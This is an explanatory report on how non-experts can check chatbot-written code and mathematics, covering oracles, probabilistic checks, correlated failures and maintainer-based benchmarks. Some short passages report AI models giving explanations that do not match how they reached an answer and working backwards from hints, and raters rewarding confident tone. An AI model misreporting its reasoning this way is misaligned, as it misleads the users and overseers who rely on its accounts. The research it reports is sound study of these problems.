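# Can non-experts trust chatbots to write code and solve maths problems, and how are the answers checked?

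## What chatbots do when asked for code or mathematics, and what checking means

A chatbot is a general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. It runs on a large language model, a text-producing program that developers have trained on a very large body of writing, including computer code and worked mathematics. People use chatbots to write programs and solve mathematical problems, and many of them could do neither unaided. Azad and Chugh (2026), in *‘Vibe coding’ is fun and easy, but there’s a major catch*, give the example of an app that tracks a household budget. Until recently, anyone who wanted one made to their own design had to learn to code or pay a developer. Now they can describe it to a chatbot and have a working version within minutes.

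In 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for telling a chatbot what software should do, running the result and asking for changes, without reading the code. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) quotes him as saying that vibe coders "forget that the code even exists". Many could not have read it anyway. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) cites estimates that 63% of vibe coding's users are not programmers. A non-expert here is someone who cannot judge the work by reading it, however well they know what they want it for. Such a person needs grounds for trusting a program or a solution that don't depend on reading the code or algebra.

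### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. During training, developers give it text and adjust its internal numbers so that it better predicts what comes next. When a user types a request, the model computes a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. It writes code the same way. When it finishes a script that averages a column of figures, for example, no computer has yet run that script.

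Predicting words well enough requires some real calculation, and two studies found language models adding numbers by methods that schools don't teach. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, added 36 and 59 without writing out the steps. One set of computations estimated the answer's rough size while another worked out the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that, for 347 + 231, separate groups of units inside the network produce the hundreds, tens and ones digits at the same time.

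Yet when the researchers asked Claude how it had found 95, it described the school method of carrying the one. Anthropic suggests this is because the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people had written, but learned to do sums separately. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its written working matched its internal computation. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it mentioned a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to produce its steps.

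These findings come from one older model on short prompts, and the method captures only a fraction of the computation, so failing to find a trace of a calculation does not quite prove that the model didn't do it. Still, the same process generates both the answer and the working shown with it, and the working may not record how the model reached the answer. Mathematicians can ignore this problem because they can check whether each step is valid, however it was produced. Non-experts cannot follow the steps, so for them a tidy derivation is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

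Learning to predict text is not enough to make a chatbot a good assistant, so developers train it further. One widely used method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare alternative answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those marks, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with the reward model. This pushes the chatbot towards answers that raters approve of. Raters mostly approve of correct answers when they can tell right from wrong, but when they can't, they may favour a clean layout and a confident tone. For code and mathematics, developers can partly avoid this problem by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check, though how much this helps depends on how good the check is.

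### What running the code adds

A chatbot with a calculator doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself. It passes 36 + 59 to a program that adds exactly. The chatbot then puts the result in its reply. The sum will be right, but the calculator doesn't check whether it was the right calculation for the question.

Running code helps more. The chatbot can run the script it has just written, read the error message, rewrite the faulty line and try again. When users had to do this by hand, it could be tedious. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* describes a non-professional who pasted 31 consecutive error messages back into the chatbot. An agent, meaning a chatbot set up to take many steps by itself, now repeats these steps unattended. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can install and test software, troubleshoot problems that appear on screen, analyse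 scientific data, and build a website and then check that its features work.

All of this removes a large class of faults that stop a program or produce a message, such as a misspelt name, a missing file or a division by zero. But when a program runs without errors and gives a wrong answer, the agent has no sign that anything is wrong unless someone has told it what the answer should be.

### Who the non-experts are

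*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders and sorted them by experience. "Non-developers" had no formal training or professional experience in programming. "Novices" had finished some tutorials, coursework or small projects, and professionals wrote or reviewed code as part of a job or research. The boundaries between the groups are not sharp. Of 96 people who classified themselves twice, about four weeks apart, 25 gave a different answer the second time, mostly moving towards the middle group.

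Sorting people by programming skill alone misses an important group of users, experts in other fields. A marketer who asks a chatbot to analyse sales may be unable to read a line of the script but still know that August sales cannot have tripled. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) studied business users like this as they judged an AI's analysis of data. Someone with no training in programming or the subject can neither read the script nor recognise an implausible result. A beginner in programming might find the line that calculates an average but miss what it does with an empty cell. Mathematics has the same range of users, from people who last studied it at school, through students halfway into a course, to biologists who know what a plausible growth rate looks like but could not derive the formula.

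### Does it run, does it do what was asked, is it safe to rely on?

People who say that a program "works" may mean that it runs from start to finish without showing an error. They may mean that it does what they asked for. Or they may mean that they can rely on it with next month's data, when other people use it, or when money or private information is at stake.

Azad and Chugh's budget app shows how a program can run without its owner knowing whether it is correct or safe. The app opens, records purchases and adds up the spending, so on the first evening it seems to do what its owner asked. It is harder to see whether it calculates correctly in every situation, what happens when it crashes halfway through the month's entries, or whether strangers can get at the financial data it stores. Professional developers routinely ask these questions, but most beginners do not think of them.

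A much smaller program is enough to separate the first two meanings. Suppose the marketer has four days of sales in a spreadsheet column:

100, 200, (blank), 300

The marketer asks a chatbot for a script that calculates average daily sales. Three of the four daily figures add up to 600, and the fourth is blank. A script that skips the blank divides by 3 and gives 200, while one that counts it as zero divides by 4 and gives 150. Both run without error, and a competent programmer might have intended either. If the blank means that nobody recorded the takings that day, 200 is the sensible figure. If it means that the shop was open but sold nothing, the average is 150, and 200 overstates it by a third.

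A programmer who read every line of the code would still have to ask how it should treat a blank cell. The marketer knows what a blank means but has no particular reason to suspect that the script had to treat it one way or the other. Software often follows a convention without telling the user. Excel's AVERAGE function, for instance, skips empty cells. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* states that generated code is useful and trustworthy only when it faithfully implements what the user intended.

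Even a script that treats a blank cell correctly may give wrong results next month if someone types "n/a" in an empty cell, enters a refund as a negative sale, or pastes the same week in twice.

How much of this a user can see depends on the kind of program. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) points out that apps with a visible interface can be hard for a person to make but easy to evaluate, because users can see what they do. Anyone who presses a button that does nothing will notice the fault, but a user can't tell just by looking at a wrong average that it should have been 150.

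Mathematical solutions often can't be run the way code can, and the nearest equivalent to code that runs is a solution that reads smoothly and ends in an answer. For example, a solver who divides both sides of x² = 5x by x gets x = 5, and substituting 5 into the equation confirms it, since 25 = 25. But x = 0 is also a solution, which the division lost. The answer is enough for someone who wanted one value that works, but it is wrong for someone who asked for all the solutions, because substitution only checks the value found and doesn't show whether others are missing.

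### Specifications, tests and oracles

Software engineers call a statement of what a program should do a specification. The marketer's specification, "Give me average daily sales", was incomplete because it left out how to treat blanks. Adding "count a blank as a day with no sales" completes it. The marketer also left out a test, which pairs one input with the output a correct program must give. For example, the input 100, 200, blank, 300 must give 150.

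Somebody or something has to supply that 150. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, divide a test into an input, the program, the output it produces, and the oracle, which is whatever decides whether the output is correct. Their example is a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, it returns "false". To confirm that this is right, the oracle needs the rule that years divisible by 100 are not leap years unless they are also divisible by 400. That rule is easy to look up, but for most real programs nobody knows the right outputs in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. Researchers call this the oracle problem.

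This problem has partial solutions. One is to compare two related runs of the script. Shuffling the days should not change their average, and doubling every figure should double it, so a script that breaks either rule has a bug. The sales script passes both checks whether it gives 200 or 150. Another is to run two separately written programs on the same data and compare their results. This catches the problem, since one gives 200 and the other 150, but the marketer still has to work out which figure is right.

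When a chatbot writes the tests, or judges the output itself, Mughal and Bilal recommend asking what one would point to in defending the verdict. They distinguish seven possible sources of authority. Suppose the script gives 150 and the marketer, who regards a blank as a missing record, needed 200:

| What the verdict rests on | What happens to the wrong script |
|---|---|
| A written description of the intended behaviour | Fails, if the description covers blanks |
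| The current code, or tests that record what it does | Passes |
| A separate program for the same job | Fails, if that program skips blanks |
| An earlier version of the script | Passes, if the earlier version had the same fault |
| The model's own knowledge, with nothing written down | Could go either way |
| Criteria that a person supplies for the occasion | Fails, if the person thinks of blanks |
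| Absence of crashes and garbled output | Passes |

The second row is the one for a non-expert to watch. A chatbot that reads its own script and writes tests to match will expect 150, get 150 and report that all tests pass. Such tests catch later accidental changes, but they cannot catch a fault that was already in the script when the chatbot wrote them. Agreement among several programs from the same model is a better check, but not a very independent one, since all of them may treat a blank the same way. Just over half of the 83 studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed used no specification to reach their verdicts. Mughal and Bilal base their ranking of sources on a conceptual argument, not on measured error rates, and they accept that a bad specification can be less useful than a well-tested rival program.

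Some disagreements have no single right answer. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume that a piece of software has one true oracle (a standard for judging whether its output is correct), because one user's oracle may differ from another's. An accountant could want 150 from a column where a sales manager wants 200, and both could be right for their own purposes.

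### What the leading models can do in December 2026

Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A coding benchmark typically runs each program against tests, and a mathematics benchmark typically compares final answers with a key, so someone has decided in advance what counts as correct. The models do very well on these benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first in mathematics and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of it in software engineering. Both companies have since released successors to these models.

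Chatbots' results outside benchmarks are more striking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and that they translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can verify every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the steps with several checking programs the next day. Nobody can judge 17 million lines by reading them, so even a mathematician is a non-expert in the sense used here.

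Models do less well on ordinary work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, note that benchmarks tend to be limited to tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them. They instead tested models on the regular work of their research group, Epoch AI. In a follow-up published in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of six models met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

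In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship, describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model did the research, wrote the website, and had other agents criticise the wording and check the claims against the sources. Mollick also checked the work, with help from other AI systems, and found no major errors. The remaining problems were with the course's design. The first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and the next was a children's game. The model made each repair in minutes once Mollick had said what was wrong, but Mollick was not always sure whether the model or the request was at fault.

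## Theory: how someone can check an answer they could not have produced

### Why checking can be easier than solving

Suppose someone borrows $1,200 at 1% interest a month, wants to repay it in 12 equal monthly payments, and asks a chatbot how large each payment should be. The answer is about $106.62. To find it unaided, the borrower would need this formula, or enough algebra to derive it:

payment = 1,200 × 0.01 / (1 − 1.01⁻¹²)

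The borrower can check the answer with a spreadsheet of 12 rows, one for each month. The balance starts at $1,200, and each row adds 1% interest and subtracts the $106.62 payment. The balance is $1,105.38 after the first month, $1,009.81 after the second and two cents below zero after the twelfth, because the payment was rounded up. If the chatbot had calculated 12% interest on the full $1,200 for the whole year, it would have answered $112, and the spreadsheet would have shown the borrower overpaying by about $68.

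For many problems, checking an answer is easier than finding one, because the checker only has to test a single answer instead of searching through all the possible ones. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 works.

Other claims have no such shortcut. If a chatbot plans a delivery round, the driver can check its stated length of 90 km by adding up the legs, but to check that no shorter round exists, the driver would have to rule out all the others. Substitution likewise could not reveal the missing solution to x² = 5x.

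Random choices can reduce the computation needed for checking even further. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and multiplying two grids of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns by the usual method takes a billion multiplications. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test of the result that needs about a million multiplications each time it is run, plus some addition. To test a chatbot's claim that A times B is C, the user tosses a coin for each column of C and adds together the columns that come up heads. The user then adds together the same columns of B and multiplies A by the result, which should give the same total. If the two totals differ, C is wrong.

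Here is a small case, in which the last number in C should be 50:

| A | B | C (as claimed) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 2 | 5 6 | 19 22 |
| 3 4 | 7 8 | 43 51 |

If only the first column comes up heads, both methods give 19 and 43, and the mistake goes unnoticed. If only the second column does, C gives 22 and 51 but the quick method gives 22 and 50, which exposes the mistake. If both come up heads, the mistake shows again, as 94 against 93. If both come up tails, every total is zero and the mistake goes unnoticed. The check therefore catches the mistake in two of the four possible outcomes.

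Any wrong product passes a round with probability at most 1/2. Once all the other coins have landed, the coin for a column that contains an error decides whether that column is included. Including it changes the gap between the two totals by the size of the error, so at most one side of the coin can make the gap zero and hide the error. With fresh tosses each time, a wrong product passes ten rounds with probability at most 1/1024. A correct product always passes. The limit holds even for an answer designed to deceive, as long as the user tosses the coins after the chatbot has given its answer.

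### Where checking breaks down

Programs offer no such guarantee. A fault may affect half of all inputs or one in a million, and the user doesn't know which. A program that fails on one input in a thousand will pass 200 randomly chosen tests 82% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 such tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once. Users also seldom choose tests at random. They try the cases they have thought of, and the blank cell in the marketer's sales column caused damage because nobody had thought of it. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that statistical methods cannot feasibly measure the reliability of software on which lives depend.

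Running more tests doesn't help someone who can't tell whether the outputs are right. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 on oracles, which are ways of telling whether a program's output is correct, and related subjects. Only 56 dealt with what to do when no automatic oracle exists. The last resort in those cases is a person, who may know expectations and customs that nobody has written down.

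Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. If correct programs never crash, an oracle that only looks for crashes is complete, but it is not sound, because it also accepts many wrong programs. A suspicious user who rejects whatever they can't follow will accept few wrong answers but reject many correct ones. In general an oracle cannot be both sound and complete, so it matters how often it makes each kind of error.

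Even a check done without mistakes can miss an error if it relies on the same wrong assumption as the answer. The chatbot's loan calculation treated the first payment as due a month after the borrower receives the money. If the lender wants it on the day of the loan, the correct figure is $105.56. A borrower who doesn't know this will build the chatbot's assumption into the spreadsheet, which will then also give $106.62.

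### What an accepted answer is worth

How likely is an answer to be right, once a user has checked it and accepted it? That depends on three numbers. Let p be the model's accuracy, meaning the share of its answers that are right. Let s be the share of right answers that the user accepts, and f the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that the user accepts. Right answers that the user accepts then make up p × s of all the answers, and wrong ones that the user accepts make up (1 − p) × f. Dividing the right ones by the total gives

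P(right given accepted) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a user accepts 95% of a model's right answers and half of its wrong ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, then out of 1,000 answers the user accepts 855 of the 900 right ones and 50 of the 100 wrong ones, so about 94% of what they accept is right. If the model is right 60% of the time, the user accepts 570 right answers and 200 wrong ones, and the share that is right drops to 74%, even though the user checks just as carefully.

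The formula is easier to use as odds. Before the check, the odds that the answer is right are p to 1 − p, and acceptance multiplies them by s/f. In this example s/f is 1.9, so 9 to 1 becomes about 17 to 1. A user who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has s/f equal to 1 and learns nothing from the check, however long it took. To be 99% sure of an accepted answer from the better model, a user who still accepts 95% of right answers must accept fewer than 9% of wrong ones. For the weaker model, the limit is 1.5%.

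A more accurate model doesn't necessarily make accepted answers safer, because f may change along with p. If a new model raises p from 0.90 to 0.92 but its remaining errors are so plausible that users accept 90% of them, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 94% to 92%. A later section covers experiments on how often people accept wrong answers.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports tests of AI checkers, in which one model answered a question and a second model challenged the answer before accepting or rejecting it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first answered 151 of 198 hard science questions correctly. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as the checker, accepted 101 of the correct answers unchanged, and 7 of the 47 wrong ones. So 94% of the answers it accepted unchanged were correct, compared with 76% of all first answers.

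The same two models then took 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder benchmark. Haiku accepted 24 of Sonnet's 96 right answers and 134 of its 417 wrong ones. This means 15% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 19% of Sonnet's first answers. The difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the checking helped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to test hard claims and challenged only the parts it half understood. A non-expert could easily do the same. When GPT-5.5 answered the same questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked them, 59% of accepted answers were right, compared with 42% of first answers, so the method may still work with a more capable checker.

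### What a second check adds

One remedy is to check each answer twice and accept it only if it passes both times. If the two checks make their mistakes independently, a wrong answer passes both with probability f × f, or 0.25 in the example. Checking twice also rejects more right answers, since only 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, pass both checks. With the weaker model, the chance that an accepted answer is right rises from 0.74 to 0.84. If the second check makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, that chance stays at 0.74.

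Engineers of safety-critical software once hoped for this kind of independence. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority result. Some engineers also proposed testing without an oracle and treating an output as correct whenever two versions agreed. Someone who asks two chatbots the same question and compares the replies relies on the same idea.

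In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. After each version had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On two of those tests, eight versions failed.

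The shared faults were mostly subtle. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they make is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Students from both universities made the same mistakes, and the version written by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson cautioned that this was one fairly short program, and that voting might still be worthwhile even if it was less reliable than the theory predicted. Some advocates of N-version programming still attacked the experiment, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

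Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why people who never speak to each other might fail together. Some inputs are harder than others. Write θ for the share of programmers whose program would fail on a given input. Two programmers picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ², and averaging over all inputs gives

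P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + (variance of θ)

If the two versions failed independently, only the first term would remain. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice two versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

The same argument applies to users checking answers. Suppose that half of a chatbot's wrong answers are easy to spot, so that any check misses them 10% of the time, and the other half are hard to spot, so that any check misses them 90% of the time. The false acceptance rate for a single check is still 0.5. But two checks both miss with probability (0.01 + 0.81) / 2 = 0.41, not 0.25, and most of the benefit of the second check disappears:

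| Model's accuracy | No check | One check | Two independent checks | Two checks that find the same errors hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the missile experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used five agent tools and 23 models to write the program in three programming languages, and 48 versions passed the 200 tests. At least two versions failed together on 429 of the million further tests, compared with about 115 expected if versions failed independently. Most of the failures came from two of the program's fifteen conditions, both of which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which for a long, flat triangle is far bigger than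 the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the tool or the language often made no difference. More than half of the pairs of faulty versions from different tools failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a majority vote of three, and Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the method is useful. This average needs careful interpretation, though, because one bad version caused over half of all the failures, and voting is very good at removing a single bad version. Voting helped much less with the circle mistake. Some groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, close to the 95th percentile for single versions, which was 429.

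A second check should therefore work differently from the first. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to program versions made by different methods, and shows that this lowers the chance of several failing at once. Asking a second chatbot for the loan payment may only repeat the first one's error, since both may use the same wrong formula. Calculating the remaining balance month by month is a different kind of check because it doesn't use that formula.

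### Questioning a chatbot as an interactive proof

People rarely check an answer in one go. They ask the chatbot about a step that looks odd, read the reply and ask again. Zhang and colleagues model this as an interactive proof, a term from theoretical computer science. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover that may be lying tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true, and the verifier decides by asking for details that it is able to check. In the classical theory the verifier is an algorithm and never slips. People do slip, so the model needs two bounds for each check:

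- q is the highest probability that the check passes a false claim when the person carries it out correctly.
- c is the lowest probability that the person carries it out correctly, so they get it wrong at most 1 − c of the time.

A false claim fails whenever the person does the check properly and the check exposes the error, which happens with probability at least c(1 − q). It therefore passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). This bound allows for the worst case, in which every botched check lets the claim through.

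For Freivalds' test, q is 1/2. Someone who does each round correctly 90% of the time will pass a wrong product with probability at most 0.55 per round. To keep the overall chance of accepting a wrong product to 5% or less, they need six rounds. But one failed check means rejection, so a correct product is only certain to pass if they do all six rounds correctly. The probability of that is 0.9⁶, or 53%, even if the chatbot supplies everything they ask for. More rounds would lower the chance of accepting a wrong product but raise the chance of rejecting a correct one. Making fewer mistakes reduces both risks. If they do each round correctly 99% of the time, five rounds are enough, the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 3.3%, and a correct one passes at least 95% of the time.

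Several small checks can also be more reliable than one big one. Multiplying two matrices in full is a conclusive check only if nobody makes a mistake, and a tired person has many chances to make one in a long calculation. Zhang and colleagues work through a case in which one full multiplication accepts a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time, while five rounds of Freivalds' test, with the same total effort, accept one at most 3.3% of the time. These results depend on figures they assumed for mental effort. If the full multiplication takes half the effort they assumed, its maximum error rate falls to 3.4%, and the small checks have almost no advantage.

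Their other main example is less encouraging. A chatbot draws up a conference timetable with ten sessions and says that it contains no clashes. The organiser can break this claim into 100 requirements, for example that a speaker called Lee is not booked for two overlapping sessions, and check one at random in each round. Each check is easy, but if there is only one clash, a random check lands on it one time in 100. If the organiser also overlooks the clash in 10% of the checks that should reveal it, it would take 332 passed checks in a row to bring the chance of accepting a faulty timetable below 5%. Going through all 100 requirements once would be quicker. Freivalds' test does much better because its coin tosses combine many entries into each total, so one wrong number changes at least half of the possible totals. A timetable clash shows up only in the requirement it breaks, and a bug in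 a program is often just as hard to find.

Under this model, an ordinary conversation with a chatbot proves little. Asking "are you sure?" or requesting a clearer explanation has an unknown chance of exposing an error, so a good reply adds nothing to the evidence, although it may suggest where to look next. The chatbot's replies can also steer the user towards the sound parts of the answer. To guard against this, the organiser has to write the list of requirements before the conversation starts and keep drawing some checks from it at random.

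Nobody has yet measured c for real users. Zhang and colleagues did not test any people, and their guarantees need a lower limit that holds at every point in the conversation, which an average success rate would not establish. The guarantees also cover only one fixed claim. When a check fails, most users ask the chatbot to fix the answer and then check again, and they may miss an error in the new answer. If a chatbot cannot solve a problem, and each wrong attempt independently has a 50% chance of getting past the user, the chance that at least one of five attempts gets past is 97%.

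### Should anyone read the code at all?

Some programmers think the worry about checking AI-written code will pass. They say that forty years ago, people who wrote in assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions, distrusted new high-level languages such as C. Today hardly anyone reads the machine instructions that a compiler produces from C code. These programmers expect that hardly anyone will read AI-written code either, and that English will be the new programming language.

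*Can chatbots craft correct code?*, published by the software security company Trail of Bits in December 2025, replies that a compiler must preserve the meaning of the programmer's code, and if it doesn't, the compiler has a bug. Chatbots don't have to meet this requirement. The same request can produce different code on different days, and a request like "fix the authentication bug" doesn't specify what the bug is or what would count as fixing it.

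Exact instructions don't entirely solve this. The engineer at the company who wrote the reply gave three leading chatbots of the time a C function that adds one to a whole number, and asked them to translate it into Python. All three wrote the obvious Python function. But C stores such numbers in a fixed amount of space and doesn't define what happens when the result no longer fits, whereas Python produces a larger number. Whether that difference matters depends on what the original programmer was relying on, which isn't clear from the C code.

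The engineer stresses that a compiler gives the same output every time, but the point about the input seems stronger. A chatbot that always wrote the same script for average sales, and always skipped the blank cell, would be consistent but still wrong for a shop that had sold nothing that day. A C program already specifies what the computer should do in nearly every case, so the compiler only has to translate it, whereas an English request leaves many cases for the chatbot to decide. A better model can guess well, but it can't look up a decision that the user never made. The analogy would fit better if the user supplied a complete specification and a machine proved that the code met it, which is possible for some programs.

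Trail of Bits recommends treating a chatbot's code like that of a junior developer who is new to the project, with a thorough review and tests before anyone uses it. A non-expert can't do the review, but one of the company's own cases suggests that they could do some of the testing. Vendetect, a tool that searches two software projects for copied code, crashed because a developer's project contained two files whose names differed only in a capital letter, and the Mac's file system could not tell them apart. The developer asked Claude for help, and Claude wrongly blamed a complicated function and rewrote it. The explanation seemed plausible even to the engineer who had written the function. The rewrite stopped the crash but broke the tool, which then reported nothing. A user could have noticed this without reading any code, by trying the tool on two projects that they knew had code in common.

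## Graded trials of AI-written code

Most coding benchmarks grade a model's program by running it on test cases with known results, which the researchers hide from the model. These hidden tests are easy to run, but they cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. Some researchers instead ask a software project's maintainers, who decide what goes into it, whether they would accept a change that a model has written. Others use fuzz testing, which feeds a program large amounts of random or mangled input and records whether it crashes or hangs (keeps running without finishing).

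These methods can give different results for the same program. The marketer's script, which skips the blank cell and gives average sales of 200, fails a hidden test where the expected answer is 150. A maintainer might accept the script but ask for a comment explaining what it does with blanks. The script would probably pass fuzz testing, because a script can get the average wrong without crashing.

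### Would the maintainers accept it?

SWE-bench Verified, long the best-known coding benchmark, contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to change. Each task is a problem that the project's developers have already fixed. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check whether its fix works. The benchmark has faults. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model the company tested could reproduce the original human fix.

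In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of whether software projects would want the AI-written changes that pass the benchmark. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 of the benchmark's tasks. Two of them work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, which produces documentation, and one on the testing tool pytest. The changes came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, much as they would in their normal work, and either accepted each one or asked for revisions. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each change, though they may sometimes have guessed.

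For its main comparison, METR used only changes that had passed the hidden tests and counted the rest as rejected. To check whether this was fair, it also showed the maintainers 31 changes that had failed, covering 27 tasks. A good change had failed the tests on only one of those tasks.

Maintainers don't always agree with each other, or with decisions their own project made years ago. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Suppose a model passes the tests on 60 tasks out of 100 and the maintainers accept its changes on 24. Its adjusted acceptance rate is 24% divided by 0.68, or 35%, which is 25 points below its test score.

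METR found that maintainers' acceptance rate, adjusted for their inconsistency, was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after the adjustment.

Some of the rejected changes worked. The maintainers could give one of three main reasons for rejecting a change: it didn't fix the problem or had bugs, it broke something else, or the code was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Someone who only runs the program would not notice poor code, at least at first. So "roughly half" is not an estimate of how often the programs gave wrong results. The mix of reasons also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more basic failures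 among the changes that passed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality.

The gap does not seem to come from maintainers being fussy about final details. They also estimated how close each change was to being acceptable. When METR counted every change that was more than 80% of the way there as a pass, the models' scores were still about half their test scores. About 85% of the human changes met that standard. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, but only one maintainer reviewed the changes for each of Sphinx and pytest, so these differences could reflect the project or the reviewer.

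METR notes that the models had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually get comments and revise their work, and that better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The tasks were also small, with the human fixes changing about 17 lines on average.

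The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. Some programmers replied that models improved noticeably soon afterwards, with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. They may well be right, but people had made similar claims throughout 2025, and a flat line fits METR's acceptance rates at least as well as a rising one. Five models are too few to establish a trend.

### A benchmark built on maintainers' standards

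Newer models have since been tested on FrontierCode, a benchmark that measures something similar. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, released it in June 2026 and a harder version in October. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains the grading, which the later version largely keeps. Maintainers write down in advance what a change must do for them to accept it, instead of reviewing each change, and spend more than 40 hours on each task. Automatic tests check whether the program behaves correctly, and a language model judges matters such as readability. A change that fails any of the criteria marked as "blockers" scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the other criteria it meets.

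Each task's author looks for gaps in the criteria by acting as a lazy programmer and trying to write a bad solution that passes. The author also writes a good solution that differs from the official one, to make sure it also passes.

In one of the checks, the grader runs the model's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. A test that passes there cannot have detected the fault. Someone who asks an agent to fix a bug could do the same without reading any code, by having the agent's new test run on the old version first.

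An example from Lu and colleagues shows how much a maintainer's standards can differ from a user's. The task was to send every warning in a program through one new function. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the function and printed the others directly. Users would see exactly the same text, so a non-expert would have no reason to complain at first. But if a developer later changed the function to save warnings in a file, it would save only the first line of these warnings. Bypassing the function broke a blocker, so the change scored zero.

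Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) puts more weight on what a request leaves out. For instance, the request may describe a bug in one part of the program when a neighbouring part has the same bug. A model that fixes only the first has done what the request literally asked, but the criteria expect it to look for the second. The official solutions are also bigger than in version 1.1, with 89% more changed lines on average. Cognition ran the models in this table and reported each at its best setting:

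| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
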